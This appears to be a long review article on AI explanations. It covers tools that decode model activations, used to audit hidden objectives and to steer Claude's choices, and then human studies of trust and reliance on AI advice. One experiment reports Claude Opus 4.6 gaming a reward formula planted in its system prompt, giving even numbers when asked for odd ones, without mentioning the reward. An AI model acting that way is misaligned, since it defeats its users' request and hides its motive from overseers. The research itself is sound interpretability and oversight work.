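Some individual descriptions did help. In one case, the code fragment \*&a5 was a by-product of decompiling, which turns a finished program back into readable code, but Gemma explained it as a trick to stop a compiler from optimising the code. The predictor had to judge what Gemma would do if the user pasted the fragment on its own. From the transcript, it first attributed the mistake to the surrounding code. But the NLA's descriptions mentioned preventing optimisation at every token of Gemma's explanation and never mentioned decompiling, which suggested a memorised association. The predictor then correctly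 predicted that Gemma would repeat the mistake without the surrounding code.

In another case, the NLA's descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing the default stopped Gemma from looking it up. The descriptions were about giving examples of famous streamers. This explanation was very plausible because xqc is a famous streamer, and the predictor wrongly concluded that the default didn't matter.

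### Why the same tools did better in audits

These results seem to conflict with the auditing experiments, in which an NLA helped an agent discover a model's hidden objective. Karvonen and colleagues give an explanation similar to the one Jakkli and colleagues gave for activation oracles, that training a secret into a model leaves unusual traces in its activations. If a model has learned to hide the word "moon", an auditor can look for a concept that keeps appearing in the activations but never in the prompt. With randomNum, the cause is in the prompt along with many things that aren't the cause, so the auditor needs to know which of them affected the model's decision, not just which ones its activations represent. The tools rarely provided that information.

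The study covers only behaviours whose causes can be found by editing the prompt, and anyone who can edit the prompt doesn't need an NLA to find them. Auditors most want such tools for questions that no clean edit can answer, such as whether a silent suspicion of being tested made a model behave well. Karvonen and colleagues regard their result as a bad sign for those harder questions, though not a direct measurement of them. It is also unclear how well any tool could have done, because some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

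The study also does not settle where the missing information is. Activations may not contain the causal link, in which case researchers would have to study the weights or the circuits that connect one activation to the next. Or activations may contain the link, but the tools fail to express it. The researchers barred the predictor from changing activations as well as prompts, since that would come close to running the experiment it was meant to predict.

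One defence of NLAs is that they are for suggesting hypotheses, not for choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that NLAs are often needed even for that. They described four behaviours from the NLA paper, such as answering English prompts in Russian, to two older Claude models. They left out the causes that the NLA had helped to find and asked for five guesses. For every behaviour, the reported cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. This makes those cases weaker evidence that NLAs are useful, although the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made them easier to guess. Someone would also still have to find out which of the five guesses is right.

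### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

The best evidence that NLA descriptions can capture something a model relies on comes from experiments that used edited descriptions to change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Without any edit, the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, as if the model had chosen its rhyme in advance.

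The researchers rewrote this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor (AR) turned both the original description z and the edited one z′ into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the model's real activation h at the line break:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}, \qquad \Delta = AR(z') - AR(z)$$

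The number α sets the strength of the steering. Once α reached 0.5, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked cleanly only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same method worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

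The second experiment avoids the problem that pushing a model towards "mouse" might make it write "mouse" whether or not it had planned anything. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula it always gave an odd number, so the formula clearly affected its answers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description of the activation at the end of the formula, and steered the model with the difference between the edited and original versions, averaged over five descriptions. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than when they steered it with a random vector.

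The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it is hard to explain the change as a simple push towards particular words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the change as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about the reward before it chose a number. But small changes to the prompt or the size of the reward greatly affected how often the model gave even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

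In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld accept that the steering shows a causal connection, but suggest that it may work like adding a sentence to the prompt stating that even numbers bring a penalty. The steering adds the difference between the two rebuilt activations, which carries the content of the edit, so the model would respond to that content whatever the original activation meant. The steering would push in the same direction whether the original state was a belief, a copy of the instructions or a leaning towards some kind of answer.

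The difference between a belief and a copy of the instructions may not matter much to someone who only wants to know what would change the decision. A more serious gap is that inserting new information shows that the model can use it at that point, but doesn't quite show that the model had been using what was there before. A closer test would delete the reward from the description without adding a penalty, and see whether the model went back to odd numbers. Even so, these experiments test descriptions in a way that a reconstruction score can't. Šekrst and Geld suggest making the procedure routine. An auditor would edit a claim about what an activation does, and mark the claim as unverified if the rebuilt activation didn't change. If it did, the auditor would steer the model with the difference and check whether its behaviour changed as the claim implied.

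### Whether a hint caused a wrong answer

In November 2026 Bazzani and Mossing returned to planted hints with a test that separates what a model represents from what it relies on. They showed Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in each of the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. They also ran the last question without the square to find out whether the model chose the wrong option because of the square or would have made the same mistake anyway.

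The researchers collected 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the NLA's description of the activation at the final square, along with 48 labelled examples, and asked how likely it was that the square had influenced the answer. An earlier test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same sort of squares but asked only whether the squares in a transcript marked right or wrong answers. An NLA can pass that earlier test by describing the text, but to pass the newer one its description must convey something about what the model would have done otherwise.

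Scores on the newer test, like some others, levelled off after the first 100 rounds of the NLA's reinforcement learning, and giving the NLA more layers and earlier tokens didn't raise them either. Citing the CHIVE result, Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances, and that the NLA may already report all of that information. That would explain both findings. But each description in this test covered only one token, from before the model had written its answer, so the hint's influence might have been easier to read elsewhere.

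### Training models to predict themselves

Even if the tools can't predict the effect of an edit, the model itself might. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, on tens of thousands of CHIVE claims about their own behaviour. After giving its own answer, the model was given a claim that some edit would change the behaviour, and had to reply "Yes" or "No". Qwen3.5-397B also ran the investigations of itself, so it couldn't simply have been learning from a more capable investigator.

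Both improved substantially on claims from new investigations, including some of a different kind of conversation. Their AUCs came within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8's on the same transcripts. The training also carried over to planted hints, which it hadn't included.

But the models probably didn't do this through special access to their own workings. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, on the same claims about Qwen, and then trained both on the same claims about Llama. A model with special access should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, but neither did. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* had found such an advantage with the same two models and planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues don't know why the results differ, but they suggest that the advantage may be fragile or may take more data to appear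 when the behaviour is so varied.

A yes-or-no answer also helps only someone who has already thought of the right edit. An open-ended explanation could reveal a cause nobody had considered. The researchers therefore separately trained the same models to write the full findings of an investigation when asked why they had behaved as they did, but this worked much less well.

The contrast is clearest for a set of posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The user added an opinion to each post, such as being pretty sure that the poster was in the wrong, and the model's verdict matched it. The opinion had changed the verdict in half the cases, and in the other half the model would have reached the same verdict without it. Accurate explanations would cite the opinion only in the cases where it had changed the verdict.

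| Model | "Yes, removing it would change my answer": opinion mattered / didn't matter | Blames the opinion when asked why: opinion mattered / didn't matter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% / 100% | 1% / 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82% / 9% | 84% / 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 11% / 0% | 61% / 31% |

After training on yes-or-no claims, Qwen3-8B could distinguish quite well between cases where the user's opinion had affected the decision and cases where it hadn't. After training on explanations, it attributed the decision to the opinion almost every time in both kinds of case. The larger model did better, but it still did this in nearly a third of the cases where the opinion hadn't mattered. Claude Opus 4.8, given the same transcripts, attributed the decision to the opinion every time. An explanation that names the user's opinion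 is very plausible, but in these posts it would have been right only half the time.

Karvonen and colleagues also measured the counterfactual simulatability of the open-ended explanations on new CHIVE claims by having five language models of different strengths predict the effects of edits, with and without the explanation. Explanations from the untrained models did not improve the predictions. Those from the trained models helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones worse, because the explanations confidently described specific edits and effects that were often wrong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* had reported that models' explanations of themselves do help with prediction, but it studied decisions about tables of facts, while CHIVE concerns odd behaviour in open conversation, which could have many more causes.

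The open-ended training did work on one measure. When an investigation had found a single clear trigger, such as a particular phrase, the trained models mentioned it more often than the untrained ones. The researchers treat this as preliminary because the same system produced both the training data and the test. A model can also mention the right trigger among several wrong ones, and a reader who can't run the edits can't tell which one is right.

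## What calibrated trust is, and why understanding does not guarantee it

Readers who can't test an explanation still have to decide whether to act on the model's answer. A loan officer may get a recommendation to refuse an applicant, with a few sentences of reasons, and must accept or overrule it. An explanation could teach her a lot about the model without making her any better at deciding when to accept its recommendations, so researchers have to measure understanding and judgement separately.

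### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the system's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice and found that researchers still often confuse the two. Someone may have to rely on a system they distrust, or may trust one mainly because it tends to agree with them.

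Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by recording what people do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found a correlation of 0.43 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice. Self-reported reliance therefore accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. If users report more trust after reading an explanation, that is weak evidence that they will follow the AI's advice more often.

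Over-reliance means accepting advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. As rates, they are

$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{wrong answers given}}, \qquad \text{under-reliance} = \frac{\text{right answers rejected}}{\text{right answers given}}$$

### An AI that is right 70 times in 100

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. With only two possible answers, a user who rejects a wrong one is always right. Here are three users:

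| User | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Times the user agrees | Times the user is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 70 | 30 | 100 | 70 |
| Agrees at random, 70% of the time | 49 | 21 | 70 | 58 |
| Catches 20 errors but rejects 10 right answers | 60 | 10 | 70 | 80 |

The figures for the random user are averages. That user agrees with the AI as often as the AI is right, but does worse than someone who accepts every answer. The selective user agrees just as often as the random user and gets 22 more answers right. In the worst case, a user who agrees 70 times accepts all 30 errors, rejects 30 right answers, and is right only 40 times. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a similar calculation for an AI that is right two thirds of the time. A user who follows two thirds of its advice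 could be right anywhere from 33.3% to 100% of the time. Matching the agreement rate to the AI's accuracy is therefore not enough, because the result depends on which answers the user accepts.

An explanation can therefore also improve results without improving anyone's judgement. If a persuasive text led the random user to agree 80% of the time, still at random, the score would rise from 58 to 62.

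Something like this may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Adding explanations in words raised appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people corrected it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The study found no evidence that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes earlier work in which people tended to believe long, plausible explanations without closely checking their facts or logic, which would lead them to accept more advice whether it was right or wrong.

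### What the user would have answered alone

The selective user's 80 right answers don't show that the AI had any influence. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from a case where the user agreed with the AI before seeing its advice. Most studies therefore ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, then let them change their answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 did this.

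In 2023 Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for such experiments, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out in full. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the user starts out wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the user starts out right and the AI is wrong:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{user switches to the right answer}}{\text{user first wrong, AI right}}, \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{\text{user keeps the right answer}}{\text{user first right, AI wrong}}$$

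Suppose two people, Ann and Ben, both end up with the selective user's results. Ann never looks at the advice, so her first answers are her final ones. Ben starts with 74 right answers and changes some after seeing the advice.

| | Switches when wrong and the AI is right | Stays when right and the AI is wrong | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 0% | 100% |
| Ben | 10 of 20 | 20 of 24 | 50% | 83% |

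Their rates of over-reliance and under-reliance are identical, but only Ben gained anything from the AI.

An explanation can improve one of these measures while making the other worse. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that example-based explanations raised RAIR by 0.3% to 32.9% compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered RSR by 1.0% to 24.6% compared with no explanation. The baselines differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the examples made people more willing to switch to the AI's answer, whether or not it was right.

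### Trust that follows the AI's chances of being right

Trust is calibrated if it rises and falls with how likely the AI is to be right. Measuring this requires an estimate of that likelihood for each case. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, used the model's confidence, which they had checked against how often the model was right.

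In one study, 72 online workers judged from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 40 people, they gave their own answer and then chose between it and the AI's. The AI's confidence in these cases was spread evenly from 50% to 100%. Workers who couldn't see the confidence score chose the AI's answer about equally often at every level. Those who could see it chose the AI's answer much more often when its confidence was above 80%, so their trust was better calibrated.

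However, their final answers were no more accurate. The AI was right 75% of the time and the workers alone 65%. The workers knew when to doubt the AI, but their own answers were less accurate than the AI's even on the questions where its confidence was lowest. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes comparing people with the best result anyone could get by combining their answers with the AI's. In this task, that result may not have been much better than what the AI achieved alone.

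Nine more workers saw a bar chart of how much each fact had contributed to the AI's answer, calculated with Shapley values. The chart was meant to help workers recognise a doubtful prediction, because no bar would stand out. It improved neither calibration nor accuracy, though nine people are far too few to rule out a modest benefit.

### Knowing what an agent wants and choosing the right one

An explanation might be expected to calibrate trust by helping people understand how an agent works, and therefore when to use it. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, tested both steps with three agents that played Pac-Man. They had trained one agent on the game's normal rewards, where eating blue ghosts gives the most points, one to eat power pills and one to stay alive.

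Participants saw five screens from each agent's play. Some could also move a slider that turned each screen into an altered version, on which the agent would supposedly have made a different move. For instance, if the ghost disappeared from the altered screen, the ghost had presumably affected the original move. Participants then picked the objects that mattered most to each agent and scored a point for each agent they got right.

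The 30 people without altered screens scored an average of 0.8 out of 3, the 28 whose screens came from an older method scored 1.18, and the 23 whose screens came from the new method scored 1.65. The new method's lead over both other groups was statistically significant. The lead may be slightly overstated, because the researchers excluded people who had never looked at the altered screens, and this could only remove people from the groups that had them.

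To measure calibrated trust, Huber and colleagues asked participants which of two agents should play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer. The altered screens did not significantly improve these choices. The researchers attribute this to the choice also requiring knowledge of the game. An aggressive agent can score more than one that survives longer, because it hunts blue ghosts, but people often assume that longer survival means more points. Someone could correctly see that one agent avoids ghosts and another chases them, and still pick the wrong one.

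The altered screens were also often unfaithful. When the researchers ran the three agents on screens made by the new method, the agents made the intended move only 46% to 59% of the time. Apparently, the screens could help people work out which objects mattered even when the alterations did not produce the intended move.

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) found a different mismatch between understanding and choice. It studied an agent that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker sometimes forced it to make dangerous moves. The study compared three kinds of explanation. A local explanation gave the expected reward and risk at particular moments. A global explanation was a graph of the agent's whole strategy, with its states labelled in English. A combined explanation added the rewards and risks to the graph.

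The 270 participants answered questions about what the agent would do, why, and whether it would succeed. For agents with a safety mechanism, they were right 68.9% of the time with local explanations, 73.7% with global ones and 77.4% with the combination. They were also asked to pick the safer of two agents, only one of which had a safety mechanism. Averaged over three mechanisms, 70% chose correctly with local explanations, 84% with global ones and 81% with the combination. Adding rewards and risks to the graph was therefore associated with slightly better answers about the agent, but not with better choices of the safer agent.

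The separate results for the three mechanisms show a wider gap:

| Safety mechanism | Questions right, local | Chose the safer agent, local | Questions right, combined | Chose the safer agent, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvExRL | 74.4% | 40% | 81.1% | 70% |
| RRL-MF | 68.8% | 93% | 78.9% | 90% |
| SQRL | 63.3% | 77% | 72.2% | 83% |

With both kinds of explanation, participants understood the AdvExRL agent best but were least likely to recognise it as the safer one. Each condition had only about 30 people, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the gap between 40% and 93% is unlikely to be due to chance. Participants had also watched videos of the agents succeeding and failing, which may have influenced their choices more than the explanations did. The combined graphs predicted only about a third of the moves made by the agents with safety mechanisms, so a person could read a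 graph perfectly and still expect the wrong move.

### Describing an agent and predicting it

Understanding itself can take more than one form. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) had 124 people with no AI training study an agent playing a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which of four objects on the map the agent would attack, then saw what it did. One group also saw saliency maps, one saw bars that split the agent's expected reward by source, one saw both and one saw neither. Both explanations were visual, but a later experiment with chest X-rays included text.

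At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions. Only the group that had seen both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the group that had seen neither. The bars also showed a flaw in the agent, which had learned to expect penalties for damaging its allies even when it was attacking an enemy. Only eight people noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars.

No kind of explanation was consistently best for predicting the agent's next move. At three of the 14 decisions, the people who had seen both explanations were the least accurate and those who had seen neither were the most accurate. One person without explanations got one of these right by reasoning that the agent would attack the weakest enemy. People with both explanations tried to take everything into account, and some complained of confusion. The group with both ran out of time 17 times, compared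 with 10 for the other three groups combined.

Anderson and colleagues' results complicate any attempt to improve trust through understanding, although the study didn't measure trust. The group that described the agent best would have been a poor choice to supervise it at those three decisions, but these were that group's worst cases, and it did better at others.

### Telling users about a model's limits

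Developers could instead tell people directly where a model is weak. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tried this in a preregistered study, with hypotheses and plans published beforehand. The 418 participants, a representative UK sample, each rated 15 AI predictions about whether a skin lesion was a melanoma. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a saliency map.

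Before starting, one group saw no examples of the AI's predictions. A second group saw examples in which the AI was confident, a third saw examples in which it was unconfident, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction. Participants then rated their trust in each prediction from 0 to 100.

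Learning about this weakness didn't make people more cautious. Their average trust was about 73, compared with 67 in the group that had received no examples. Perhaps the warning made the system seem honest, but this group had also received the most information overall, so the warning may not have been the cause. It is unclear whether their trust was better calibrated. The researchers compared the ratings with six measures of the AI's performance, and the two groups differed significantly on only three.

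There were five sets of 15 cases, and the set people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how far their trust was from the AI's performance, while the introduction added about 3%. Part of that gap comes from how the researchers measured calibration. The AI's accuracy differed between sets, so the distance would have varied even if everyone had given identical ratings. For the trust ratings themselves, the figures were 6.4% for the set and 5.4% for the introduction.

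Ventura and colleagues also expected calibration to improve with experience but found no sign that it did. However, participants never learned which predictions were correct, so the 15 cases gave them little to learn from. The study measured trust without requiring participants to act on the predictions, and people who gave the same ratings might have relied on the AI quite differently.

### Explanations that cite evidence

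*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied people who knew their subject and cared about the result. In two quiz tournaments, 23 experienced players formed nine teams and played alongside 16 AI agents. For each of 1,440 answers, a team gave its own answer, saw answers from two AIs with confidence scores and short explanations, and then settled on a final answer.

The teams used the advice well. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, compared with the 77.6% they would have scored by always picking the better of the two AIs. They gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one in only 1.7% of the cases counted, and failed to adopt a right answer in 3.9%.

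Those rates are low partly because the advice seldom tested the teams' judgement. When a team was right, at least one AI usually agreed with it. In the 62 cases where neither did, over-reliance was 12.9%. In 31 cases, the team was wrong, one AI agreed with it and the other had the right answer. Teams kept their wrong answer in 64.5% of those cases.

Teams made 12% more appropriate switches, from a wrong answer to a right one, when explanations cited specific clues from the question. This is the most encouraging result for explanations in words among these studies, but it is a correlation. Gor and colleagues didn't vary the explanations experimentally, and agents that cited clues may also have been better agents or had easier questions. If the effect is real, a likely reason is that players could check a cited clue against the question, even if the AI hadn't used that clue.

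Players didn't always go by such useful signs. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the explanations and tested how well each one predicted whether the AI was right and whether players chose its answer. Signs that the AI had understood the question, as rated by a language model, best predicted whether it was right, while the presence of quotation marks in the explanation best predicted whether players chose its answer.

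## A picture, a text, or both: what users did

The usual explanation for an AI's reading of a medical image is a heat map over the image, and a language model can now add a sentence giving reasons. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested whether doctors judge the AI's advice better with the heat map, the sentence or both.

### One network, four displays

Kayser and colleagues recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, the system suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. Every participant saw 20 X-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a text and 20 with both. The researchers shuffled the order of these four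 sets and presented them as the work of four different AI models, although the same network made all the suggestions.

The network reduces an X-ray to a grid of 7 × 7 squares and describes each square by 1,024 numbers. One part of it combines the squares into a score for each possible finding, which determines the suggestion. The heat map comes from Grad-CAM, an attribution method that works backwards from that score:

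$$M_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big), \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here A^k_ij is the k-th number for the square in row i and column j, and s is the score for the suggested finding. The weight w_k measures how much s would rise if the k-th number rose slightly, averaged over the 49 squares. Squares with a large M appear bright.

Another part of the network writes the text from the same grid and the suggested finding. It learned to write from sentences in radiologists' reports that link a finding to visible evidence, often with its location, size or certainty. Suppose the network had learned to suggest pneumonia because of a label that one hospital puts on its films. The heat map might be bright over the label, but the text would probably still mention a cloudy area in the lung, because that is what radiologists mention. Sharing a grid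 with the classifier therefore doesn't guarantee that the text is faithful. The same was true of the self-driving car whose explanations came from observers' remarks.

### When a correct explanation misleads

Three expert radiologists rated the correctness of each explanation from 1 to 7. Explanation correctness concerns the facts of the case, such as whether there really is a cloudy area where the text puts one. If the advice was wrong, the radiologists rated how correctly the explanation pointed out things in the image that would be relevant to the suggested finding. An explanation could therefore be mostly correct when the advice was wrong, or full of errors when the advice was right. Kayser and colleagues named the four possibilities:

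| | Low explanation correctness | High explanation correctness |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice wrong** | "Revealing": errors in the explanation can expose the mistake | "Misleading": true details make the mistake convincing |
| **Advice right** | "Confusing": errors in the explanation can put the reader off | "Convincing": true details support the right answer |

In one case, the system wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of the lungs, but the radiologists had rated its explanations highly. Participants were more likely to accept the suggestion when they saw those explanations.

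Averaged over all the cases, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four displays. But when the advice was wrong, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heat map alone. Each participant saw about six wrong suggestions per display, or about 510 per display across all participants, so 7.3 points is roughly 37 extra mistakes.

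Text had the opposite effect when the advice was right but the explanation was poor. Participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text alone than with a heat map alone, and 5.7 points more accurate than with both. They agreed with the system 67.3% of the time with text alone, against an average of 63.8% for the other displays. Text seems to have made people slightly more willing to agree with the system, whether or not its advice was right.

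The combination did best in revealing and convincing cases, where the correctness of the explanation matched the correctness of the advice. The table gives accuracy in those cases, with the average time per X-ray and the average rank that participants gave each display afterwards:

| Display | Accuracy when explanation and advice matched | Seconds per X-ray | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
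| No explanation | 77.3% | 36.0 | 2.98 |
| Heat map | 79.1% | 39.6 | 3.11 |
| Text | 76.5% | 42.8 | 1.85 |
| Both | 83.6% | 43.1 | 2.05 |

The accuracy figures are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between images. Estimated accuracy with the combination was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation, 7.1 points higher than with text alone and 4.5 points higher than with the heat map alone. Elsewhere, the paper reports a gain of 4.3 points from the combination in these cases but does not state what it was compared with.

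In misleading and confusing cases, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with heat maps and by 3.9 with the combination, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. Doctors can't know in advance which kind of case they are looking at, so the benefit of the combination depends on how often a system's explanations are good when its advice is right and poor when its advice is wrong. The study can't show how often that happens in ordinary use, because the researchers chose images to cover the whole range of explanation correctness as evenly as possible.

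Which images counted as matching cases also varied by display, because the radiologists rated each kind of explanation separately. For the display without explanations, the researchers had to sort the images by the average rating of the explanations in the other displays.

### Correcting for the number of comparisons

Researchers who make many comparisons will find some significant differences by chance. Kayser and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Each comparison has a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the displays had no effect. The correction sorts the p-values of all m comparisons from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

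$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

Only the comparisons with the k smallest p-values then count as significant. Suppose six comparisons have p-values of 0.003, 0.004, 0.03, 0.04, 0.3 and 0.6. Four of them are below the usual limit of 0.05, but only the first two remain significant after the correction, because the third would have to be at most 0.025 and the fourth at most 0.033.

In the X-ray study, some effects lost their significance after the correction, but the combination's gain in matching cases remained significant, with p-values below 0.005 against both no explanation and text alone. The paper reports p-values only as below 0.05 for the extra mistakes with text alone when the advice was wrong. The over-reliance on text, which the researchers call "severe", is therefore less certain than the benefit of the combination.

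### Adding text to a heat map, or a heat map to text

A hospital that already uses heat maps would want to know what text adds to them, while one that already uses text would want to know what a heat map adds. The same results give quite different answers:

| | Adding text to a heat map | Adding a heat map to text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | +1.1 points | +7.3 points |
| Accuracy when explanation and advice matched | +4.5 points | +7.1 points |
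| Accuracy when right advice had a poor explanation | +0.9 points | −5.7 points |
| Time per X-ray | +3.5 seconds | +0.3 seconds |

(The changes of 1.1 and 0.9 points come from subtracting one published difference from another, and are small enough to be chance.)

Adding a heat map to text apparently removed most of the extra agreement that text produced. This helped users when the advice was wrong and hurt them when it was right but badly explained. Adding text to a heat map made little difference in either situation. Adding text did help in matching cases, but the evidence for this is weaker, since the p-value was below 0.05 only before correction. Neither addition significantly improved accuracy across all cases.

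Kayser and colleagues suggest that participants combined the heat map and the text to work out when the AI was wrong. For instance, a reader who would have accepted the text alone might doubt the advice after seeing the heat map highlight an irrelevant part of the chest. Participants' ratings partly support this. When they correctly rejected wrong advice, they rated less correct heat maps as more useful, but only when the heat maps were shown alone. The same pattern did not appear for text or for the combination.

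Participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. Text had the best average rank, although slightly more people ranked the combination first (40.0%) than text (38.9%). Participants also rated text highest on all five qualities the researchers asked about, including trust and transparency. They estimated that the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate.

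### Other experiments with text and visual explanations

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared text and visual explanations of an AI's advice on choosing meals for people with diabetes. Participants answered each of 20 questions alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation or another kind of support. The visual explanations highlighted and labelled the parts of the picture behind the AI's choice. Neither text nor visual explanations significantly improved how well people distinguished right advice from wrong. Showing the AI's confidence did, as did having the AI ask questions that made people reflect.

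Only 18 participants received each kind of support, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. No participant saw text and visual explanations together. The paper also reports accuracy inconsistently. The abstract says that text improved accuracy, but one passage of the results lists visual explanations both as improving accuracy and as having no significant effect.

The advice had a large effect before anyone saw an explanation. When the AI was wrong, people who had started with the right answer gave it up in 94 of 203 cases. When the AI was right, people who had started with a wrong answer switched to the right one in 200 of 481 cases.

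Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, varied text and highlighting independently, which makes it possible to measure what each adds to the other. Their 95 participants, about half of them trained tutors, judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 labelled each piece of praise as effective or not, and was right 80% of the time. It also wrote reasons and highlighted words in the praise. Averaged over all the participants, the results were:

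| Display | Wrong answers when the AI was wrong | Wrong answers when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 70.8% | 17.0% |
| Label and highlighting | 72.4% | 15.0% |
| Label and text | 77.4% | 13.5% |
| Label, highlighting and text | 77.9% | 12.1% |

Text significantly increased the mistakes people made when the AI was wrong and reduced those they made when it was right. Highlighting had no significant effect on either. Adding text to highlighting lowered accuracy by 5.5 points when the advice was wrong and raised it by 2.9 points when the advice was right. Since four fifths of the advice was right, overall accuracy rose by about 1.2 points, which was not significant. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same changes would have lowered overall accuracy.

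The first column overstates how many mistakes the AI caused, because people working without AI got 52.6% of the same kind of case wrong. But the difficulty of the cases can't explain the increase with text.

Unlike the heat map in the X-ray study, the highlighting didn't reduce over-reliance on text, possibly because GPT-4 produced both the highlighting and the text to support its own label, whereas Grad-CAM calculated the heat map from the classifier's score. GPT-4 also highlighted only words it classed as signs of effective praise. Three of the four wrong labels in each set marked effective praise as ineffective, so those cases may have had little highlighting.

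### Whether the reader can check the text

The best result for text comes from a task made of words. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 students logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The AI was right on six of the ten questions. Of the four groups, one saw only its answers and another also saw explanations written by a language model:

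| | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers | 62.5% | 89.2% |
| Corrected wrong answers | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% |

Students with these explanations did better than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time. They also did better than students who saw explanations by human experts (55.5%) or the AI's probability for each answer (47.0%). This is good evidence that text can improve judgement, instead of only increasing agreement. The improvement in correcting errors is less certain than the one in accuracy, because the paper gives the same test statistics for both, which may be a copying mistake.

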